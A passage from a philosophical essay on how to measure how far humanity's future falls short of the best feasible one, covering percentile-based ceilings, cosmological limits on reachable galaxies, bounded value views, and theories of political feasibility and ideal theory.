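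| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 99th percentile | 0.28 | 11% | 5% |

The average future falls far short in every row, but the size of the shortfall depends on the percentile. Two people who agree completely about how the future will go may therefore report a tenth and a thirtieth.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition calls for the 99.99th percentile, but they use the 99.9th when they present this model. The difference can move a future from one of their categories to another. They describe a future worth 0.48 as best feasible, but by their official definition it has 74 per cent of the best feasible value. That makes it mostly great, but short of the 90 per cent needed for a near-best future. About one future in 3,800 in the model is near-best by that definition.

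The slip also matters for their main argument, which is that most plausible moral views are "fussy". A view is fussy if, on that view, a mostly-great future is very unlikely for a humanity that survives but tries no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. They suggest a chance below 1 per cent as a rough guide. If the toy model stands for such a humanity, mostly-great futures have a 0.6 per cent chance with the official percentile and 1.6 per cent with the one in the example, so the view counts as fussy only with the official percentile. It would be unfair to rest much on the 1 per cent line, though, because they offer it only as an illustration.

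It is also unclear whether the line of 10,000 futures should include those in which humanity dies out. Moorhouse and MacAskill refer to "all futures", but the table includes only those in which humanity survives. With a 20 per cent chance of extinction, including futures that end in extinction lowers the unit point only from 0.64 to 0.63.

The toy model probably understates the effect of changing the percentile. No product of the factors can exceed 1, so the best futures cluster just below that limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves compare the value of the future to individual wealth, where people who do well on every factor end up hundreds of times richer than people who do well on most. Suppose that value has a similarly long tail, and that each tenfold increase in value is a hundred times less likely. If the lowest value is 1, the average is 2, the 99th percentile is 10 and the 99.99th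 is 100. The average future then has 20 per cent of the best value if we use the 99th percentile, and 2 per cent if we use the 99.99th. On a bounded view with a low limit, most surviving futures may already be close to the limit, in which case the choice of percentile hardly matters.

The unit point also changes with our beliefs about what is likely, even if our view of how good any particular future would be stays the same. Suppose we learn that none of the five factors can rise above a half, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a half. The average future is now worth 1/32 of what we thought. But the 99.99th percentile has shrunk by the same factor, so the average future still has 4.9 per cent of the best feasible value. MacAskill and Trammell describe a version of this problem in a footnote. If we came to think that the best feasible future was much less valuable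 than we had thought, the expected fraction could rise while the expected value of the future fell. They avoid this by keeping the original unit point when comparing expectations before and after learning something new.

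## How much could the physical universe allow?

Physical possibility is the most permissive standard for what humanity could achieve, because no change in human motives or institutions could break the laws of physics. The best feasible future can't be better than the best physically possible one, and it could be much worse, since even with one-in-10,000 luck humanity may leave most of the universe untouched. Moorhouse and MacAskill still start from a physical quantity, the number of galaxies within reach, when they estimate how far a modest society falls short on a linear view.

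### What we can still reach

Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group. Beyond it, the expansion of space carries other galaxies away from us, and according to the standard cosmological model this expansion is speeding up. As a result, a signal leaving Earth today will never reach some galaxies, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything such a signal could reach the affectable universe. It is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. We can see much further, out to 46.4 billion light years, because the light arriving now left those regions when they were far closer to us. Fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still within reach.

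The radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year every year, and about three more galaxies become unreachable. This is because space is expanding, so a signal passes fewer galaxies in each year of travel than in the year before. A signal that leaves a year later misses the first year, when it would have passed the most galaxies and covered about one light year, measured in today's distances.

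A year's delay would put about three galaxies out of reach, or about one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent and a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach. Bostrom has stressed how large such losses are in absolute terms, but they are tiny fractions of the total for any delay that people now alive could cause. Ord points out that a year's delay would be offset if it improved what the civilisation did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

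Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure of 20 billion galaxies matches Ord's, which he rounded up from 17.5 billion because nobody knows exactly how common galaxies are. Ord puts the number of stars between 10²¹ and 10²³, and Moorhouse and MacAskill use 10²².

The number of galaxies is only a rough measure of resources. About 98 per cent of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7 per cent, so a civilisation that could exploit black holes might get over fifty times more energy from the same stars. Computers also need less energy to erase information when it is colder. Ord calculates that the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation in 500 billion years as it could today, although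 he treats this as an upper bound because hardware may not work at such low temperatures. If value were proportional to computation, a civilisation that settled every galaxy but used their energy on arrival could achieve less than a billionth of the physical maximum.

### What settlement would take

Settling a galaxy is much harder than sending a signal to it. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation might settle other galaxies with small machines that build copies of themselves from local materials. The plan starts with taking Mercury apart to make solar collectors. The first collectors power the mining for more collectors, so the available energy grows exponentially and Mercury is used up in about 31 years. Electromagnetic guns then launch probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a rocket to slow down on arrival, builds more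 collectors and launches probes at the surrounding stars.

The launches need at most about six hours of the sun's output if the self-copying machine weighs 30 grams, and up to 11,400 years of it if the machine weighs 500 tons, which is still short by cosmic standards. The speed of the probes affects the outcome much more. In the table, I converted Armstrong and Sandberg's distances into shares of the affectable universe's volume.

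| Launch speed | Distance reached, in billions of light years | Approximate share of the affectable universe | Galaxies reached, by their count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 1.5% | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | 7.6 | 10% | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 | 53% | 4.13 billion |

Their galaxy counts are lower than Ord's partly because they include only bright galaxies. The probes also coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ships that stopped to refuel and accelerate again could maintain half the speed of light and reach half the radius, or an eighth of the volume.

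The distances and energies follow from known physics, but much of the rest is conjecture. Nobody has built a machine that can land on an asteroid and copy itself, let alone one that still works after billions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task. The first assumption looks reasonable given that an acorn weighing about a gram can build a tree that makes more acorns, though an acorn has soil, air and water and doesn't have to land after traveling at half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their estimates of rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the most vulnerable parts of the design. If there were ten times as many large dust particles, even leaving the Local Group would be difficult.

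On a linear view, these doubts hardly matter for a small society but matter a great deal for a civilisation that spreads widely. If ships can't do better than coasting at half the speed of light, an ideal society confined to the Milky Way has about one 300-millionth of the best feasible value instead of one 20-billionth. A civilisation that uses 1 per cent of the affectable universe perfectly has 1 per cent of the best feasible value if all of it is within reach, but about two thirds if only 1.5 per cent of it is.

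### Linear views

On a linear view, an ideal society around one star would have about 10⁻²² of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, which is a stand-in for a tiny number. A literal count of stars would make it far smaller.

The value a civilisation gets from each unit of resources matters as much as the amount it controls. A civilisation that settles half the affectable universe and gets a fifth of the possible value out of each galaxy ends up with a tenth of the best feasible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think even a fifth may be optimistic, because the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. They cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that people's most intense experiences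 differ a lot in intensity, but it is weak evidence of how much value a future civilisation could get from a given amount of energy.

Someone with a linear view might also have reason to treat each further galaxy as less useful than the last. If there were some chance of producing infinite value, she might put resources into the most promising ways of doing so first, so later galaxies would go to less promising ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention this possibility but leave it for others to explore.

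### Two kinds of limit

A simple function shows why a limit on the value of the whole universe makes a bounded view practically linear, while a low limit on the difference humanity makes does not. Suppose first that the limit applies to the whole universe, and let T be the total amount of good in it. The function is

value = T / (T + K),

which rises towards 1 but never gets there. K is the amount of good at which the universe is halfway to the limit. Suppose K is a million, other civilisations contribute a million units of good, and humanity can add at most one. If humanity adds half a unit, it achieves 50.00001 per cent of the increase that a full unit would bring. Humanity can move along only a short stretch of the curve, and that stretch is almost perfectly straight.

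Now suppose the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes. The function is the same, but T is now what humanity adds, measured in ideal star systems. If K is a quarter of a star system, common-sense utopia has a value of 1/1.25, or 0.8, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration.

| Extent of an ideal society | Linear view | Limit on the whole universe | Low limit on humanity's difference |
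|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻²² | About 10⁻²² | 80% |
| The Milky Way | One 20-billionth | About one 20-billionth | Almost 100% |
| Half the affectable universe | 50% | 50.00001% | Almost 100% |

This happens only if the limit is low. If K were a billion galaxies, value would still be close to linear for a society the size of the Milky Way, even if the limit applied to the difference humanity makes.

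The argument about the whole universe depends on there being a great deal of value elsewhere, and the universe is probably large enough for that. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) cites a lower bound on its size, with 99 per cent confidence, of about 7.7 times that of the observable universe. Humanity could then reach at most about 0.6 per cent of the whole. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* allows for a "small universe" in which we can already see everything there is. But a large universe could also be nearly empty of life. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation starting two billion years ago could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, even at half the speed of light, yet we see no sign of anyone. If humanity is alone, the million units of good from others do not exist, and a limit on the value of the whole universe is the same as a limit on the difference we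 make.

An infinite universe could make lost value impossible to measure. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin argue in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology* that recent cosmology implies infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours. If these civilisations add up to an infinite amount of good, nothing humanity does can raise the universe's total value. The best feasible future is then exactly as good as extinction, and the fraction of achievable value that is lost is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

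### What a limit on our difference costs

Even with a low limit on the difference humanity can make, a large civilisation may fall well short of that limit, depending on how we count suffering and other bads. Suppose the limit applies to goods and bads separately, and a civilisation spans all 10²² stars but has one star system as bad as common-sense utopia is good. It would score nearly 1 for its goods and −0.8 for its bads, or about 0.2 overall, while common-sense utopia with no bads would score 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that such views make a mostly-great future very hard to reach, because a single bad star system among 10²² is enough to prevent one.

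If we subtract the bads from the goods before applying the limit, the one bad star system hardly matters. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, has the same value as extinction, and adding one common-sense utopia raises that value to 0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that such a small change could matter so much. I agree, although it is stranger that happy galaxies could cancel out the misery, and someone who accepts the subtraction has already accepted that.

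However we count bads, a limit on humanity's difference can also favour a prospect that is worse for the universe. Suppose a distant civilisation will produce either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability, whatever we do. Humanity has two plans:

- **Plan A** adds 10 units either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20.
- **Plan B** adds 21 units if the distant civilisation produces nothing and 1 if it produces 10, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11.

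Plan B is better for the universe. Its worse and better results each beat plan A's, so it is at least as likely to reach any given amount of good. But suppose the value of our contribution approaches a limit, and a contribution of 10 units gets 80 per cent of the way there (K = 2.5). Plan A then has a value of 0.8, while plan B has an average value of about 0.59 (from 0.89 and 0.29). Plan A scores higher because a steady contribution from us counts for more than one that arrives when the universe would otherwise have nothing.

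Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and I think it is a serious problem for a view about how good the universe is. It is less serious for someone who only wants to describe how much humanity achieved. She could accept that plan B is better for the universe and still say that plan A makes humanity's contribution more reliable. But then her fractions measure humanity's achievement, and she can't use them alone to decide which future would be better.

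### When cosmology changes

Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this episode to criticise certain ways of putting moral theories on one scale, but it also affects what fraction of the best feasible value a society achieves under a single theory. Before the discovery, someone with a linear view could have thought that an ideal society filling the known universe would achieve all the value possible. Afterwards, she would have had to conclude that the same society would achieve less than a billionth of the best feasible value.

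Moorhouse and MacAskill can reply that her first estimate was wrong, since their definition uses a well-informed observer's probabilities rather than hers. But nobody knows those probabilities, so any actual estimate has to rely on the cosmology of its time.

The cosmology behind Ord's limits could change again. The limits assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy with a number, w, which is −1 if the density is constant. Ord reported in 2021 that the best estimates were within about 10 per cent of −1. If w lies between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and only finitely many galaxies are within reach. Outside that range, the future of the universe looks very different and the limits may not hold. *Forecast for the Next Eon* imagines a civilisation in a universe with infinitely many galaxies and no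 horizon limiting how many it can reach. In such a universe, physics would set no ceiling on value under a linear view, so finite reach would no longer be a reason to think that a best future exists.

New evidence could also lower our estimate of the best feasible value. If we learned that dust makes it impossible to leave the Local Group, then on a linear view an ideal society limited to the Milky Way would have at least one fifty-fifth of the best feasible value, instead of one 20-billionth. Its share would be larger if we counted stars instead of galaxies, because most of the group's other galaxies are dwarfs. For someone who accepts the low limit on how much difference humanity can make, the discovery would change almost nothing, because an ideal society around one star would have about 80 per cent of the best feasible value either way.

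## Do human motives and institutions limit what counts as achievable?

The laws of physics rule out few of the futures that people hope for. Severe poverty, for instance, could end without new technology, because an equal share of the world's output would put everyone well above the World Bank's poverty line. Whether ending it counts as achievable depends on how much of human behaviour we take as given.

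On a physical standard, an outcome is achievable if it breaks no law of nature, whatever people's current motives and institutions. On an institutional standard, people must be able to reach it through laws and organisations that they could build and then keep running. For ending poverty, that might mean a tax that voters in rich countries would keep paying for decades, and officials who would pass the money on. On a moral standard, an outcome is achievable if it would happen if everyone did what they morally ought to do. Poverty would end on that standard too, if people who can prevent it at a modest sacrifice ought to do so. It is much harder to say whether poverty would end on the institutional standard.

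### When is an outcome feasible?

Philosophers who study political feasibility have mostly tried to define something like the institutional standard precisely. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's *Political Feasibility* starts from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. It proposes one test that sorts outcomes into feasible and infeasible, and another that compares how feasible they are.

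Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns this pair of tests into formulas. An outcome O is feasible if

P(O | A) > 0

for at least one action A that some person or organised group can choose. Only a hard constraint can make an outcome fail this test. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, and so are some temporary limits, such as the most money a builder could beg, borrow or steal for a project this year. Soft constraints, such as an entrenched economic system or widely held religious beliefs, make success less likely without ruling it out. They affect how feasible an outcome is:

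degree of feasibility = P(O | the best available action).

Lawford-Smith thinks it is more useful to compare how feasible outcomes are than to apply a yes-or-no test, because almost everything passes that test. She doesn't want the end of global poverty to count as feasible merely because every country could take some step that might eventually lead there, so she asks for whom an outcome is feasible. She treats other people's motives as soft constraints on what an agent can achieve, but not the agent's own, because otherwise people could escape an obligation by refusing to try.

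Suppose one rich government's best policy would have a 1 per cent chance of ending severe poverty worldwide, because so much depends on other governments. An alliance of all the rich governments might have an 80 per cent chance. Ending severe poverty is then barely feasible for the government but highly feasible for the alliance. But Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a way of making decisions together, so the 80 per cent figure applies only if such an alliance exists.

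In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood describes his 2007 proposal with Geoffrey Brennan that an outcome is feasible for an agent if the agent would be reasonably likely to achieve it by trying. The definition is conditional on trying because many feasible outcomes are very unlikely. For example, Australia could invade Tuvalu, though it almost certainly won't. The Australian government could not stop all recreational drug use however hard it tried, so that outcome is infeasible.

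Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, borrows an idea from economics, the production frontier, which bounds the combinations of goods that an economy could make with its labour, capital and raw materials. Wiens applies the idea to social outcomes and also counts technology, institutions and motivation as resources. On this account, an outcome is feasible only if we could acquire all the resources it requires, starting from those we have now. Resources can grow over time, because a society can invest in better institutions or use education to change what people care about.

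All the required resources must also be attainable at the same time. In one of Wiens's examples, an outcome requires 12 units of institutional capacity and 20 units of motivation, among other things. Suppose a country has 25 units of effort and can turn each into one unit of capacity or one unit of motivation. It can meet either requirement alone, but meeting both would take 32 units of effort. A campaign to end poverty may fail in this way if it competes with other reforms for the same political goodwill.

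The accounts disagree about people who can't bring themselves to try. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and that someone is drowning in water with harmless jellyfish in it. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect of his trying. On Brennan and Southwood's proposal, the rescue is feasible for him. Lawford-Smith's formulas seem to give the same answer because they also assume that the agent chooses to act, though she allows that an extreme phobia can leave someone unable to act. On Wiens's account, fears limit a person's motivational resources, so the rescue is infeasible at the time. Such a rescue may be feasible by next summer if Phelps could overcome the phobia with therapy.

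Voters in rich countries may be in a similar position. If they would end severe poverty by trying, Brennan and Southwood's proposal counts ending it as feasible for them, even if they have little desire to do so. On Wiens's account, it is infeasible if no available education, persuasion or reform could make enough of them willing to pay. He thinks people can be unwilling for reasons other than selfishness. Governments may want to cooperate but hold back because they can't be sure that others will do their part, which he thinks happened to international economic cooperation between the two world wars.

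All of these accounts are easiest to apply to a person or an organised group, and humanity is neither. Southwood points out that many political questions are about whether a disunited collection of people could become a group that acts together, so we can't answer them by supposing that the group already exists and tries. Some institutions may also develop without anybody deliberately creating them. He suggests that gradual evolution might be the only realistic prospect of democracy in a dictatorship. Severe poverty might similarly end through economic growth that nobody directs, in which case asking who could end it would miss the most likely route.

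### Estlund on unwillingness and inability

Suppose human nature is such that voters in rich countries can't bring themselves to pay to end severe poverty. The philosopher David Estlund argues that they may still be required to pay. He accepts for the sake of argument that nobody ought to do what they are unable to do, but he denies that being unwilling makes someone unable. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020), a summary of his book on the subject, gives an example from his own lectures, where he could easily dance like a chicken but will not.

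Estlund (2011) argues in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* that selfishness doesn't free people from a requirement, even if it goes deeper than a decision not to dance. He gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and nothing stops him from wrapping the rubbish and putting it out for collection except that he is too selfish to bring himself to do it. It would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness excuses him. Estlund concludes that Bill is able to put the rubbish out, because a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up.

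Suppose Nina stands behind Bill with the same excuse, then Kim, and eventually the whole human race. Each person's case is the same as Bill's, so if selfishness doesn't excuse Bill from the requirement, Estlund argues, it doesn't excuse any of them. He adds that if human nature could cancel requirements, people would be free to be cruel as long as cruelty was natural to humans, which he finds absurd.

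The argument depends heavily on the definition of ability, and critics have focused on it. Wiens disputes the inference that someone who cannot bring themselves to do something is still able to do it, and Estlund (2016) responds in *Reply to Wiens*. *The Relevance of Human Nature* (2015) argues that Estlund's objection fails, though in a way that points him to another route to the same conclusion.

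The queue may add something, however. We are confident that Bill could put out his rubbish partly because his neighbours manage it. If no one had ever managed something, under any upbringing, we would have much less evidence that anyone could. Widespread failure may therefore bear on whether people have an ability, even if it doesn't excuse those who have it. This matters less for severe poverty, since many people already give money to strangers.

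Estlund's moral standard doesn't require maximum effort. His main example is an imaginary economy devised by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which taxes make all incomes equal and everyone still works to earn as much as possible before tax. Critics objected that people would then have to give up unprofitable scholarship or music, and Carens conceded that the duty was too demanding. Estlund accepts such limits for the sake of argument. He insists only that they rest on a moral judgement that these pursuits are reasonable, because people's inclination to pursue them doesn't justify the limits.

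These limits affect what counts as the best achievable future under the moral standard. If people may spend evenings reading to their children when they could be doing more good elsewhere, a humanity that never did anything wrong might still fall well short of the best future that physics allows. On a linear view, for instance, the best future might require settling billions of galaxies, and it's far from obvious that staying home would be wrong.

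### Rawls's realistic utopia

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, gave human nature a larger role. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he aims to describe a "realistic utopia", and he borrows Rousseau's idea of taking "men as they are" and laws as they might be. The phrase "men as they are" refers to people's moral and psychological nature and how it works under different institutions, so Rawls doesn't treat their present behaviour as fixed. He thought that poverty and starvation, like war and persecution, result from political injustice and would eventually disappear if people established just or at least decent institutions. His realistic utopia therefore includes the end of severe poverty, although that would take very different institutions from today's.

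Rawls and Estlund disagree about whether justice would require less if human nature turned out worse than Rawls hoped. In Rawls's theory, the principles of justice are those that people would agree to in an imaginary contract, and nobody may agree to terms they know they couldn't keep. Estlund imagines that talented people can't help resenting less gifted people who are equally well off, and that this resentment would wreck an equal society. On Rawls's approach, the contract would then have to reward talent, and the result would count as perfect justice. Estlund agrees that a society might have to put up with such resentment, but he denies that putting up with it would make the society fully just.

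A common reply to Estlund is that a standard nobody will meet can't guide action. Southwood quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who compares theories that make infeasible demands to "manuals for how God ought to have ordained the order of things". Estlund answers that an ordinary duty can also be one that nobody will meet. He discusses a professor who ought to accept a book review and write it, but who won't write it if he accepts. Whether the professor should therefore decline is disputed, but nobody thinks his expected failure cancels his duty to accept the review and write it.

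Estlund treats Carens's economy the same way. Society might be required to build it and comply with it, yet be right not to build it because people won't comply. He calls an institutional proposal worthless if it ignores how people will behave, so he and his critics may agree on almost every policy. They disagree about whether a society that adopts the best workable policy has done all that justice requires. People can care about that question even if they have no use for the answer. Estlund compares it to cosmology and higher mathematics, which most people value apart from their applications, and he thinks an informed concern for justice is part of being a good person.

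### How expected behaviour sets the ceiling

Moorhouse and MacAskill's ceiling, the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, doesn't match any of the three standards. It comes from a probability distribution over futures, and any sensible distribution accounts for how people are likely to behave. Human virtue is therefore one more uncertain factor, and a future that depends on it counts towards the ceiling only if it is likely enough.

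Suppose that if humanity survives, it has one of three kinds of future. If everyone does what they ought to do, the future is worth 1. If people with ordinary motives build unusually good institutions, it is worth 0.6. Any other future is worth 0.06. The table shows how the ceiling changes when two forecasters disagree only about how likely it is that everyone will act well.

| | Pessimist about human virtue | Optimist about human virtue |
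|---|---|---|
| Chance of the future worth 1 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Chance of the future worth 0.6 | 1% | 1% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fraction for a future worth 0.06 | 10% | 6% |
| Fraction for the average future | 10.9% | 6.6% |

The pessimist's best future has a one in 100,000 chance. This puts it above the 99.99th percentile, so the future worth 0.6 sets the ceiling instead. The optimist's best future has a two in 10,000 chance, which is enough for it to set the ceiling. Both forecasters expect almost the same value from the future, about 0.065 and 0.066 before rescaling. But the pessimist reports that we will achieve a larger fraction of what is feasible, because she expects less of people at their best.

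Keeping the original unit point, as MacAskill and Trammell do, works for a single forecaster but doesn't help two people who start with different opinions of human nature. They would have to agree on which future gets the value 1, or report their estimates on a scale that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast.

Estlund could fairly object to using the pessimist's ceiling to measure how well humanity had behaved. That would be like the council lowering its standard for rubbish collection because Bill is unlikely to meet it. But the percentile is sensible for estimating how much we could gain by working for a better future. For that purpose, a possibility that depends on nearly universal virtue and has a one-in-100,000 chance may deserve little weight.

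Southwood notes that it would be odd to call it feasible for someone to win ten lotteries in a day, although nothing in her circumstances rules it out. If any non-zero chance were enough, such flukes would count as feasible. The percentile cutoff excludes them, but it also excludes improbable kindness, even though people can choose to be kind.

How much virtue the ceiling leaves out depends on the forecast. When Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how hard it is to reach a mostly-great future, they assume "no serious, coordinated efforts" to promote the best outcomes. If we took the ceiling from futures without such efforts, it would be lower. Suppose it were 0.3 without them and 0.6 with them. A future worth 0.2 would then reach two thirds of the lower ceiling but one third of the higher one, so it would count as mostly great only by the lower one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of the best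 feasible future doesn't mention this restriction, and leaving it out makes more sense, since people may well make such an effort.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the third essay of the series, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether deliberate effort could bring about a near-best future. They point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. People might similarly steer towards a near-best future, either because most of them come to share an accurate view of what is good and act on it, or because those who do can trade with those who don't. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second route is more likely.

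Assumptions about what people will aim at and how they will bargain raised MacAskill's own estimate at least fivefold. He had earlier put the expected value of a surviving future at less than 1 per cent of what it might be, then moved closer to 10 per cent, and settled on 5 to 10 per cent after further analysis. Because he takes seriously the possibility that people will aim at the good, his ceiling probably includes a fair amount of virtue. It would still exclude the complete moral success that Estlund has in mind if the chance of such success is below one in 10,000.

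### Blame, planning and forecasting

The moral standard is the right one for criticism. Southwood suggests that infeasibility limits the claims we can use to decide what to do, but not those we can use to hold people to account. If someone deliberately burns a rare book she borrowed, she can no longer return it and there is no point in her planning to, but its owner can still blame her for not returning it. Similarly, if rich countries have made poverty harder to end, the difficulty doesn't clear them of responsibility.

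People can fall short of the moral standard without anyone in particular being to blame. Estlund allows that a motive such as fear of heights can excuse a person who fails to cross a glass bridge to save a life, though crossing was still required. He also imagines a patient who needs one doctor to operate and another to stitch the wound. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Cutting without stitching would only make the patient's death agonising, so the surgeon seems to have been right not to cut, and the other doctor had no wound to stitch. Estlund concludes that the two together can fall short of a requirement that neither had alone. Poverty may persist for a similar reason if each government's contribution would be wasted without the others'.

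Planning requires something like the institutional standard, because planners have to work with the people and organisations they can get. Wiens doubts that anyone can confidently locate the frontier of feasible outcomes beyond the medium term. Southwood says people often call something infeasible when they only mean that it is unlikely, expensive or wrong. For example, someone may call ending severe poverty infeasible after showing only that it would require raising taxes. *Making sense of feasibility constraints* objects that Wiens's account and that of Gilabert and Lawford-Smith describe feasibility from the outside, which gives little help to someone deciding what to do. It argues for starting from the agent's own perspective.

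A forecast depends on what people will probably do. Someone can believe that rich countries could and should end severe poverty within twenty years, yet give this a 5 per cent chance of happening. If those countries fail, the forecast may have been sound, but it does not justify what they did.

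## Do we need to know the ideal to judge or reduce the shortfall?

Most people are confident that a world without severe poverty would be better than the present one, though few have a settled picture of the best achievable world. Political philosophers disagree about what such a picture would add. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that philosophers should start with ideal theory, which describes a perfectly just society, and then turn to nonideal theory, which covers what to do in a society that falls short. He held that we judge existing institutions by how far they depart from the ideal without good reason, and that reformers need the ideal as a long-term aim.

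Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, attacked this approach in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He thinks we mostly need to know which of the available options is less unjust, and that we can't learn this from a theory of the perfect society. Whether he is right depends on whether we want to rank futures, measure a shortfall or choose a route.

### Ranking futures

Sen points out that we can tell whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley without knowing that Everest is higher than both. Knowing which option is best doesn't settle how the others compare either. In openDemocracy's account of Sen's book, someone who considers the *Mona Lisa* the most perfect picture could still rank a Picasso above or below a Van Gogh. Valentini (2010) discusses the resulting claim that knowledge of the perfectly just society is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing imperfect ones.

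A society that more closely resembles the ideal isn't necessarily better. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the general result in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*. If an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse.

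Suppose a factory has no competitors and pollutes a river. Once it has made q units, the next one is worth 10 − q to buyers. Each unit costs 2 to make and does 3 of damage to the river, so the total benefit after costs and damage is 5q − q²/2. This is highest when q is 5. An ideal economy would reach that level through competition, which pushes prices down to costs, and a pollution charge of 3 per unit, which adds the damage to those costs.

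| Competition | Pollution charge | Units produced | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 12 |
| Yes | No | 8 | 8 |
| No | Yes | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 12.5 |

Without competition, the factory keeps output low so that it can charge high prices, which also limits its pollution. Introducing competition alone doubles both output and damage. Introducing a pollution charge alone makes the factory produce much less, when it already produces slightly too little. Each reform on its own brings the economy closer to the ideal in one respect but makes the overall outcome worse.

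The same can be true of social institutions. If nobody stole, nobody would need locks, but taking the locks off our doors would not make our society better.

If we compare societies by how much theft they have and not by how many locks, as a defender of ideal theory can propose, the amount of theft ranks them and we don't need to mention a society without any. Wiens's *Against Ideal Guidance, Again* describes evaluating possible societies by basic criteria, such as how far each one realises personal liberty. If we can identify the ideal by such criteria, we can also use them to rank two imperfect societies directly.

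On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, we don't need to know the ideal to rank futures. They find the best feasible future by ranking possible futures and picking out the 99.99th percentile, so the ranking has to come first. Some other rankings do depend on an ideal. For example, we can't tell which of two forged banknotes is better without knowing what a genuine one looks like.

Estlund defends the study of ideals but grants Sen a good deal on this question. In *Just and Juster*, Estlund (2016) says that if a theory let us order the options as if on a line from less just to more just, we could choose well without ever calling anything just or unjust. We could even pursue greater expected justice when we are unsure what our choices will lead to. For that we would also need to know the distances between points on the line, because expected justice is a probability-weighted average, but not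 where the line ends.

### Measuring a shortfall

A future's shortfall is c − x, where x is its value and c is the value of the best achievable future, so we need to know c to calculate it. Futures worth 3 and 5 fall short by 7 and 5 if c is 10, but by 97 and 95 if c is 100. Moving from 3 to 5 therefore removes more than a quarter of the shortfall if c is 10, but about a fiftieth if c is 100.

The improvement is 2 in both cases, because c cancels when we subtract one shortfall from the other. So we can know that we have reduced a shortfall without any idea how large it is.

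We can also estimate the value of the best achievable future without knowing what that future would look like. Someone who knows the strength of rock can estimate how high a mountain on Earth could be, even if no mountain that high exists. MacAskill can therefore hold that humanity should expect less than a tenth of the best feasible value while advising us to act as if we had "almost no idea" what the best feasible futures would look like.

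The two are hard to separate completely, though. On a linear view, astronomers can estimate the resources within humanity's reach. But to say how far the best use of those resources would surpass common-sense utopia, we need some idea of what that use might involve, such as experiences far more intense than any people have had. Someone with no idea could still assign probabilities, but these would be mostly guesswork.

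Measuring every future against the best achievable one can also make good futures sound worthless. Moorhouse acknowledged this potential "missing mood" in April 2026, in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even our world with all the harm and pain removed might score close to zero.

### Choosing a route

In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), the American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts Sen's point that we can compare two lesser peaks without knowing which peak is highest. But he argues that if we want to reach the highest one eventually, the lower of the two may be the better choice, because it may be on the way and the higher one may be a dead end. For example, subsidies for private health insurance might quickly cover many uninsured people but create an industry that blocks universal coverage for decades.

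Suppose a country is considering three hospital reforms: letting patients choose their hospital, paying hospitals for each patient they treat, and publishing how well each hospital's patients do. Choice and payment without published results might lead hospitals to spend more on advertising and less on treatment. For simplicity, suppose the value depends only on how many reforms the country adopts, on a scale from 0 to a ceiling of 10.

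| Reforms adopted | Share of the ideal's features | Value | Fraction of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4 | 40% |
| Any one | 33% | 5 | 50% |
| Any two | 67% | 3 | 30% |
| All three | 100% | 10 | 100% |

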